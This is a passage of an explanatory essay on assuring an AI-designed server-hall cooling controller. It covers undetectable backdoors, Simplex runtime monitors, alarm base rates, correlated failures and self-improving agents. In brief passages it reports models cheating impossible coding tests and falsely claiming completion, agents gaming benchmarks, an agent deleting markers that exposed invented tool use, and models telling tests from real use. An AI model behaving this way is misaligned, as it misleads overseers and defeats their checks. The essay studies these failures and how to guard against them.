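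Their first result concerns testers who can try inputs but can't look inside the classifier. It assumes, as much of internet security already does, that there are digital signatures nobody can forge in a reasonable time without a secret key. If this holds, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient test run without the key will find even one input on which the altered version behaves differently from the original.

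The second result shows that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in classifiers produced by certain training methods, even from testers who can see all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one method, the result assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points). For another, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a faint pattern hidden in high-dimensional data.

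These assumptions are unproven, although cryptographers widely use similar ones. The second result means that a clean inspection of an untrusted network can't, in general, establish that the network has no backdoor. But it covers only two fairly simple kinds of model, so it doesn't prove that a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor from inspection in every network. It also isn't evidence that research agents plant backdoors.

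The cooling network is in a better position because of its restricted interface. Suppose the room temperature has 300 possible readings, the outdoor temperature 600 and the power draw 500. There are then:

300 × 600 × 500 = 90 million possible inputs

The 30-day trial involved 8,640 decisions, so it tested at most 0.01% of the 90 million possible inputs and could easily have missed a trigger. But undetectable backdoors depend on having far too many inputs to try, and a computer that evaluates a million inputs a second can list this network's response to every input in 90 seconds. Engineers can then use their model of the hall to look for dangerous responses.

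This method fails if the network remembers earlier readings. With just two consecutive readings, there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and listing the responses would take more than 250 years.

When detection is impossible, a user may still be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do this:

- The trainer can prove that it followed an agreed training method, using random numbers that it did not choose. This works when the client knows which method to use and only needs computing power. It is much harder when the client relies on the producer's expertise, as the cooling operator does.
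- The client can train the delivered model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive this.
- The client can add random noise to each input, so that a small, precise change no longer has a reliable effect. The client has to know how large the malicious changes can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design around it. Too much noise also makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

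The 30°C shield also limits what a backdoor can do to the room's temperature, though not the wear it could cause on the compressors.

### Evidence written by the agent

A research agent can also produce the evidence for its own policy, including simulation results, test reports and a draft assurance case. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such evidence could be seriously misleading even if the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. Their paper is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

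The argument starts with tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people often judge wrongly. Examples include deciding what a test result implies about behaviour outside the test, and combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same weakness. On such tasks, training an agent on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. In most sciences, later experiments would expose these errors. With a powerful AI system, people may discover the error only after the system has been deployed and has caused great harm.

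Bowkis and colleagues also cite errors in existing models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These errors are fairly easy to catch. The claim that errors will become harder to catch as the work becomes more difficult is a prediction, but the training process gives a plausible reason for it.

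Shared weaknesses can make it much more likely that all of an agent's reports are wrong. In the server hall, suppose the agent writes ten reports that the network is safe in hot weather, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same simulator, and there is a 5% chance that it leaves out something about hot days that would make them all wrong, that chance is at least 5%, or about 500 million times higher than if the errors were independent.

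*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, reports more encouraging results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents proposed training methods and tried to improve scores on public benchmarks. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing beat the untrained models in almost every comparison in a separate audit, in which another AI system invented new test conversations.

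According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also somewhat inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

An operator could copy several precautions from the study. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and a monitor checked that the code matched the description. A separate evaluator scored the trained models, and the operating system kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping for a lucky score. None of the 39 was a method the study reported as its best.

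However, the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the research agents, so it may have missed some of the same things they did. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The low rate of cheating is therefore weak evidence about an agent that tries hard to do so.

The study also shows that a correct measurement can be hard to interpret. The researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop on three standard tests, to make sure the new training did not make the models less capable. With their sample sizes, a method could lose about 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. Every method passed, even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues say plainly that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.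 Someone who read only that the methods preserved general capability could easily miss this.

The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues when they warn that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. Their study shows that agents can do useful safety work when someone else controls a reasonably good test. It can't show how often agents make errors that no available test detects. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with these errors, but they don't measure how often they occur either.

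The cooling operator can handle the agent's evidence in the same way. The operator can easily remeasure energy use and temperature with separate instruments, and can rerun the simulations with weather the agent has never seen. Whether the simulator includes everything that matters on a 35°C day is a matter of judgement, and the operator should leave it to engineers who know the building.

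## Independent monitoring in operation

The acceptance test ends before release, but a monitor keeps checking the policy while it runs the real building. The monitor will still be checking when the 35°C day comes, whether or not the engineers judged the simulator correctly.

A monitor is defined by what it observes, what triggers its alarm, how quickly it acts and what happens next. In the server hall, a monitor might read the servers' built-in temperature sensors every ten seconds, raise an alarm when any reading passes a limit, and hand control to the incumbent controller within a second. A monitor's alarm removes the policy from control or calls a person, whereas a shield corrects single commands. A monitor can also detect problems that no single command causes, such as too many compressor starts in a day.

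Monitoring matters more if a policy can tell a test from real use. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from those of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A policy with that ability could behave well in every test but worse in operation, and only monitoring it in operation would reveal this.

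### The Simplex design

The best-known way to hand control to a fallback is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

For example, a fast, untrusted program can sort a list, and a short program can then check that the result is in order and no items are missing. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again, so the final result is correct however bad the fast program is.

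A physical system can't redo its last ten minutes, so the checker has to act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a version that works like this:

1. The complex policy proposes a command.
2. The checker predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. From that state, the checker simulates the fallback taking over. It tests whether the system would stay within its limits until it reached a condition that engineers already know to be safe, such as a car at rest.
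4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes control now, while the system is still in a state from which it can recover.
5. A release rule determines when the policy gets control back.

The fallback has to take over early enough to recover. A car heading for the cliff at speed *v*, with braking rate *a*, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. The checker also has to allow for movement between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the region from which the fallback can recover by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If the checker runs every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres before the next check, so the fallback has to brake if a check finds the car within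 50 metres of the cliff. The 30°C rule for the server hall provides the same kind of margin.

The incumbent controller has run the hall for years, so the operator already has a candidate for the fallback. But the incumbent has only ever had to handle states that arose under its own control. Engineers would have to check that it can also recover from states that only the network creates, such as a warm room with every valve closed. If it can't, the backup cooling has to serve as the fallback.

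Some designs do not require proof in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The fallback keeps proposing recovery plans, and the checker stores the latest one that passed. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the stored plan. In one case study, neural networks that sometimes produced unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft. The checker still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

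Researchers are still working on when to switch controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for real-time systems with little computing power, but notes that the approach's success depends on finding a switching rule that is safe and still lets the high-performance controller do its work. The rule in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also covers returning control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

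The release rule can cost more than the alarms do. Suppose a monitor in the server hall gives a false alarm in 1% of hours, at random. If the network regains control after one hour, the 12% saving falls to about 11.9%. If each alarm leaves the incumbent in charge for 24 hours, the network runs only when the past 24 hours were free of alarms:

0.99²⁴ ≈ 79% of the time

The saving then falls to about 9.4%. Returning control as soon as the alarm clears avoids this loss, but the system may then switch back and forth rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chattering can wear out equipment, and it would damage compressors like the hall's.

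Simplex protects against faults in the complex policy, but not in the computer that runs it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if an operating-system fault crashes the checker or the fallback, the safety argument no longer holds. The operator should run both on a separate computer from the policy. The checker can also send a regular "heartbeat" signal, and the backup cooling can start whenever the signal stops.

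### An automatic pull-up for fighter aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted at the student over the radio to recover. A monitoring system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun fitting the system to its F-16s less than two years earlier.

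Auto GCAS follows the Simplex pattern, with a human pilot as the complex policy that nobody can verify. It predicts the path of its one recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a map of the terrain. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers gave top priority to doing no harm, then to not interfering with the pilot, and only then to preventing collisions. For example, the system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a system it relies on has failed.

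This order reflects how pilots react to false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection. To find out when a recovery would feel unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

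That margin suits a low-flying fighter, whose pilot has good reasons to be near the ground. A lift door needs the opposite balance, because failing to detect a person in the doorway is serious, while reopening for nobody takes only a few seconds. The server hall is more like the lift door, at least when a false alarm only brings back the incumbent for an hour.

ASTM, a standards organisation, has published a standard, F3269, for similar designs in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a near-term way to certify controllers that conventional methods can't verify. They also caution that a monitor adds to confidence in a system, but some confidence in the policy itself is still needed. A policy that keeps forcing recoveries relies on the fallback far more often than the fallback's designers expected.

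### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one hour in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor detects 99% of dangerous hours and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. When it raises an alarm, the chance of real danger is:

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 1%

About one hour in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor is right 99% of the time. Only about one alarm in 100 is real, because false alarms in 1% of the safe hours far outnumber the dangerous hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 10,000.

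With 100 halls, the operator would receive about 8,850 alarms a year, or 24 a day. Roughly one every four days would be real. A technician who investigates each alarm properly will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100, and could easily start closing alarms after a glance. If technicians end up missing half of the real alarms, the monitor and its reviewers together catch about 43 of the 88 dangerous hours in a year, even though the monitor alone detects 99% of them.

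An automatic response avoids this problem where false alarms are cheap. People are still needed where the response is costly, such as shutting down a hall, and a second check can reduce how often they have to decide. Suppose every alarm triggers a slower and more careful analysis, which keeps 99% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones:

| Per year, 100 halls | Monitor alone | With second check |
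|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 87 | 86 |
| False alarms | 8,759 | 88 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 49% |
| Dangerous hours missed | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Technicians now receive one alarm every two days, and about half of these alarms are real. The second check sometimes dismisses a real alarm, so one more danger is missed each year. The operator can reduce the resulting harm by running the fallback during the second check.

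Nuclear power stations arrange their protection in stages for a similar reason. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an ordinary control system, a limitation system that brings the plant back within a safe range, and a shutdown system with the strongest assurance. The limitation system can't guarantee safety by itself, but it almost certainly reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive.

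The figures for the second check assume that it does not repeat the monitor's mistakes. If half of the false alarms came from warm air reaching the sensors when someone opens a door, and the second check read the same sensors, it would confirm all of those alarms. About 4,400 false alarms a year would remain, and only one alarm in 52 would be real.

### What independence means

Two systems fail independently if knowing that one failed does not change the probability that the other did:

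P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails)

Engineers may multiply the two failure rates only if the failures are independent. In the 1970s and 1980s, supporters of N-version programming hoped to get this independence by having different people write separate versions of the same program. The computers would run all the versions and use the majority answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a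 thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail on about 127 inputs, given their individual failure rates, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

In one pair, for example, the programs' failures were far from independent. A program from California failed on 97 inputs. A program from Virginia failed on only 0.23% of all inputs, but it failed on 94 of those 97. The probability that the Virginia program failed was therefore 0.23% overall, but 97% given that the California program had failed.

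Some of the shared failures came from programmers making the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input on which the second failed.

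Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students without a disciplined development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow very different solutions. They also cited their own experiment, in which only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 found before acceptance.

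In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also noted that their programs had much lower failure rates than those the critics had published for their own. Their strongest evidence was a NASA study in which one of the critics had taken part. It tested 20 programs developed with a method close to the critics' own, and its results also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

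The criticism about size is partly valid, and Knight and Leveson had acknowledged in 1986 that their result might not extend to other programs. They also did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. In their data, a majority vote of three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often.

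*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming that systems fail independently at the reliability life-critical software requires. Joint failures would be so rare that observing enough of them would take far too long. Bloomfield and Rushby add that there is no strong reason to expect independence, because some situations are hard for every system.

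Simplex depends less on this assumption because engineers can verify its small checker and fallback directly, rather than hoping they fail at different times from the network. According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the key to reliability is a simple and reliable core component, whatever the degree of diversity.

### When the monitor is another AI system

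Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with writing many versions of a program, now that language models can write code cheaply. But language models are often trained on similar data, so their programs may share more mistakes than those written by students in two different states.

Measurements from 2025 support this concern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose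 mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Newer models may differ, but choosing a monitor from another company is not enough to make its errors independent.

A monitor also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning. Konrad and colleagues cite evidence that when reasoning models use a hint, their written reasoning often omits it.

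Sharing information with the system it checks can harm a monitor as much as sharing that system's design. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss self-driving cars in which a safety system checks the main system's actions using the same model of the surroundings that the main system uses. If the cameras and their software miss a pedestrian, the model won't include the pedestrian and the safety system won't react.

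In the server hall, the equivalent is a monitor that reads the same misplaced thermometer as the network. When that thermometer reads 2°C low, as it can, an alarm set at 30°C would not sound until the servers reached 32°C, the limit it was meant to protect. This monitor adds no protection against the fault, even if a different company wrote its software. A monitor that reads the servers' built-in sensors would detect the heat. It could also raise an alarm whenever the thermometer and the sensors differ by more than 1°C, which would reveal the misplaced thermometer while the room is still cool.

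The operator has to decide in advance what happens when sensors disagree. When an Uber self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and never correctly predicted her path. For the server hall, a sensible rule is to act on the highest credible reading.

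### Harm that a monitor can't prevent

A monitor helps only if the time needed to notice a problem, decide and act is shorter than the time before serious harm. Suppose a technician takes 20 minutes to reach the hall and start the backup by hand. At the assumed maximum of 0.5°C a minute, the room could warm by 10°C in that time, so the alarm would have to sound at:

32 − (0.5 × 20) = 22°C

The hall normally runs at about 24°C, so the alarm would never stop. Even a skilled, attentive person can't be the fallback for this hazard.

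Some harm builds up slowly but is permanent. If the network restarts the compressors 144 times a day, a temperature monitor will never raise an alarm, because the room stays cool. A monitor that counts starts, with a limit of 30 a day, would raise one after about five hours, when each compressor would have used only 0.03% of its rated life. Other harm happens in one step. If a policy with wider authority deleted the only copy of some records or emailed them to a stranger, an alarm a second later would be too late. The operator needs to restrict such actions or require approval beforehand.

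Harm is hardest to detect when nobody measures it. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, notes that monitors may fail to recognise anything beyond their specification. Suppose running the hall slightly warmer makes disks fail two years earlier. The temperature never exceeds its limit, and by the time the disks fail, the operator may have replaced the network and no longer link the failures to it. Finding such harm requires a planned study that compares disks in halls with and without the network.

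Plans of this kind are uncommon even in medicine. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of documents for 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The documents for only 62 devices (9.0%) contained a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

### Withdrawing approval

Revocation withdraws a policy's approval and keeps it out of use until someone makes a new case for it, whereas a handover to the fallback ends when the alarm clears. Konrad and colleagues argue that revocation needs thresholds and incident triggers set in advance, a named decision-maker, and a measured time from crossing a threshold to taking action. Without a trigger, evidence of harm can accumulate while nobody has a duty to respond. In their rough comparison of regulation in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, none of the five gets the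 top rating for revocation. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the law includes no rule for when a tool with persistent bias must go out of use.

Setting triggers in advance matters because people who decide later will have reasons to wait. For example, after six months of lower energy bills, each alarm will look to them like an exception.

The operator could count the alarms that survive the second check. If dangerous hours stay at one in 10,000, a single hall should have about 0.14 such alarms a month, and two or more in about 1% of months. Chance alone would rarely trigger a rule that withdraws the network after two alarms in a month. But the rule would also be slow, because even if danger became ten times more common, a hall would reach two alarms in only about 18% of months. Counting across all 100 halls works much better, because the same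 increase would raise the expected total from about 14 alarms a month to 78.

The written rule might then require the head of facilities, or a named deputy, to return every hall to the incumbent within 24 hours if the halls together have more than 30 alarms in a month. A single confirmed breach of 32°C would require the same for the hall where it happened. Someone also has to keep the incumbent ready for use. If the operator replaces the chillers and retrains only the network, the incumbent may no longer be able to cool the hall, leaving no safe replacement if the network is withdrawn.

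## Successors that produce further successors

So far, the research agent has stayed the same while it produced controllers. Suppose it now offers the operator a better research agent, which would design the hall's future controllers and eventually its own replacement. The operator can test the controllers that exist today, but approving the new agent also means relying on controllers and agents that nobody has seen.

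Trusting an agent requires different evidence from trusting a controller. A controller that runs for 3,000 days without a breach provides 3,000 observations about itself, but only one about the agent that made it. If the agent has completed 30 separate projects and every controller was sound, the calculation that bounded the April breach rate gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the chance that the next project goes wrong. That bound assumes that future projects resemble past ones, but a new research agent may work differently.

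### A machine that proves its own improvements

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a design that replaces this kind of evidence with proof. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the computer, the program's own code, the environment and a utility function, which measures expected future reward. The machine then works as follows:

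1. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a possible proof.
2. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 2 is demanding because a machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching for other rewrites. The proof therefore has to show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

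Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to reject any change it can't prove is an improvement. A cooling agent built this way would need axioms about the weather, the servers and the chillers, and a proof about everything its replacement would go on to do. The axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule out the design. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the practical difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof for a complex learning system. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but accepts rewrites based on benchmark scores. In that system, an agent deleted the markers that exposed invented tool use.

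### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Proof also runs into a problem that more computing power can't solve. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in some theory T, that the action is good. T might consist of the standard axioms of arithmetic and some axioms about the hall. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule but can find more proofs. It can't predict each of the successor's actions, so it has to argue in general terms:

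1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is good.
2. If T proves that an action is good, then the action is good.
3. So every action the successor takes will be good.

Line 1 follows from the successor's code. Line 2 claims that T is sound, meaning that whatever T proves is true. The agent reasons in T, so it would have to prove this claim in T. Löb's theorem shows when that is possible:

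If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

T can therefore prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only when it already proves A. This is useless for actions that the agent has not yet examined. If T could prove this implication for every A, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

A short proof of the theorem uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

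1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A".
2. Add the statement "A is false" to T, and call the result T*. T* proves that T does not prove A.
3. If T does not prove A, then adding "A is false" to it creates no contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* must be inconsistent.
5. "A is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves A.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates the consequence with a case adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A machine builds an assistant to find proofs in the theory that the machine itself uses. The assistant reports a proof of A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons within that theory, but it can't conclude from the report that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof will be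 valid.

For a single controller, checking every line of the proof may be practical, and a small program can do it. The obstacle matters when approval has to cover proofs that nobody has written yet, such as when one research agent approves another.

### Partial ways around the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory than its maker's, because a theory can prove that some weaker theories are sound. Each agent can then trust the successor it makes, but only for a limited number of generations. An agent that starts ten levels above the weakest theory can approve only ten generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

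Another option is to change the rule for acting, so that proving "T proves A" permits an action whenever proving A would. This handles the assistant's report, but Weaver shows that it isn't enough. An agent might prove that, for every five-minute interval, T proves that the room stays below 32°C in that interval, yet be unable to prove that the room stays below 32°C in all of them. No consistent theory of this kind can always make that inference.

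Weaver's own proposal adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, roughly one that has a perfect justification. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It therefore avoids Löb's obstacle and can still prove that all its theorems are assertible. If the original theory is sound, the new system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. An agent can use this only if its designers let it act on assertible statements, and they still have to judge from outside the system whether the original theory is sound.

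*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief and presents two modified logics that avoid it. An agent using either modified logic can reason about its own beliefs without contradiction, but those beliefs may still be false.

An agent that acts on high probability doesn't need a proof that its successor is sound. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. The paper also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own properties over time. These are basic results about idealised agents, and no one can yet use them to approve a trained network.

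An agent that trusts its future self to do a task, without any argument to support that trust, can put the task off every day and never do it.

A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, suggests working with a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the AI system it produces becomes very powerful. The equivalent for the server hall is to let research agents replace one another but never the acceptance test. The operator then judges the test from outside, and no agent has to prove its own theory sound.

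### An error budget for many updates

Even a fixed test sometimes gives wrong results, and the risk builds up over many updates just as it does over many candidates. If each of 100 independent updates has a 1% chance of a bad acceptance, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The operator can prevent this by setting a total error budget and spending less of it on each update. For a budget of 5%, the allowance for update *n* might be:

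αₙ = 5% × 6 / (π²n²)

This gives about 3% for the first update and 0.03% for the tenth. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many updates there are. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent.

The Statistical Gödel Machine that Wu and colleagues propose replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests under such a budget. The original version used this schedule. The procedure is:

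1. The agent proposes a candidate, using any earlier results it likes.
2. The test freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the method of sampling tasks.
3. It reserves the next allowance before seeing any new results.
4. It compares the two on fresh tasks and accepts the candidate only if the evidence meets the standard for that allowance.
5. It records the attempt and keeps the allowance spent, even if the candidate failed.

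With a 5% error budget, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change improves the expected score. This holds even for an endless series of updates, provided that each test is valid and the scoring method stays the same. However, the tests may not accept any changes.

Step 4 can work like a series of bets. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on the candidate before each task. After the task, it multiplies the money by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected amount never rises, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The first update passes if the money reaches about 33, and the tenth if it reaches about 3,300. The operator can check the total after every task without invalidating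 the result.

Tighter standards require more evidence, but the increase is modest. Wu and colleagues also give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks. If a candidate's average score is 0.1 higher than the incumbent's on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives it a 90% chance of passing with about 2,300 tasks as the first update, 3,800 as the tenth and 5,200 as the hundredth. Smaller gains take many more tasks to confirm. If the tenth candidate were only 0.01 better, it would need about 380,000. Later updates often bring smaller gains, so a chain may stop because testing requires too many tasks, even if good successors still exist.

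In a simulation about settings for numerical integration, Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds. At one of the two accuracy levels they tried, a policy that adopted candidates after a quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one candidate that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the sequences. Their test on a real learning system consisted of only two attempts. The procedure accepted one image classifier and rejected the next, which shows that it can run but is little evidence about long chains.

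The guarantee also requires that candidates can't alter the evaluator, the test data, the test's code or the budget record. Restarting the program must not reset the count of attempts. Wu and colleagues distinguish certifying a trained model from certifying the procedure that trained it. The operator has to make the same distinction between a cooling controller and the agent that designed it.

A looser standard, under which each new version only has to be not much worse than the last, can let performance decline even when every test is correct. Wu and colleagues cite 2021 work by Feng and colleagues on this problem, called "bio-creep", in medical prediction models. If the cooling operator tolerates a loss of one percentage point at each update, 12 updates could use up the entire 12% saving. Comparing each candidate with the original network as well as the latest one would reveal this decline.

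### Limiting what the agents can become

An agent can also weaken its own evidence by making its models too flexible. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For example, predictors based on a polynomial of degree 29 in one variable can fit any pattern of "yes" and "no" labels on 30 different days, even random labels, so a perfect fit to those days would be no evidence about day 31.

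Suppose an agent raises the degree whenever that improves its fit. Each change looks beneficial, but the family of predictors the agent could reach has no limit. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the source of data, only if the VC dimension of the whole family it can reach has a fixed limit. Limiting the VC dimension of each version isn't enough, because the versions together can be more flexible than any one of them.

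One proposed rule accepts a new version only if it meets two conditions. The version must belong to a family of predictors whose capacity K the operator fixed in advance, and its measured error on validation data must fall by more than 2ε + τ, where τ is the required improvement and ε bounds the measurement error for every predictor in the family at once. Because this bound covers the whole family from the start, the agent can reuse the same validation data for many updates. The Statistical Gödel Machine instead accounts for the chance of error separately in each test.

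Each accepted update then reduces the true error by at least τ with high probability, which limits how many updates the rule can accept. If the error starts at 20%, the lowest possible error in the family is 5%, and τ is one percentage point, the rule can accept at most 15 updates.

The initial validation can require very many examples. Ignoring constant factors, ε is about √(K/*n*) for a family with capacity K and *n* validation examples. A family with a capacity of 3 million, roughly one for each weight in the cooling network, would need about 300 million examples to bring ε down to 0.1. Collecting one every five minutes, a single hall would take almost 2,900 years. A family with a capacity of 20 would need about 2,000 examples, which would take about a week to collect, though successive readings in a hall are far from independent.

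Large networks often predict well without meeting such a bound, because the guarantee has to hold even for the worst possible source of data. Exceeding the cap removes this guarantee but does not show that learning will fail. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with an incentive to expand may try to weaken the gates. If the agent can edit the gates, they need a guard, and that guard needs its own guard. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have fully solved this regress.

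### When an update changes its own test

Both methods assume that the conditions used to judge an update still apply after the update is adopted. But a cooling controller can change those conditions. If it cools one hall unusually well, the company may move more computing work there, and the heat load will no longer match the one in the test.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, subtracts a penalty for such shifts. The certified gain is:

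L − ε × W

L is a statistical lower bound on the candidate's gain over the incumbent. W is the distance between the two versions' reward distributions in the test, and ε is now an estimate of how strongly an update changes its surroundings. If L is 0.03 and W is 0.04, the certified gain is 0.01 when ε is 0.5 and −0.01 when ε is 1.

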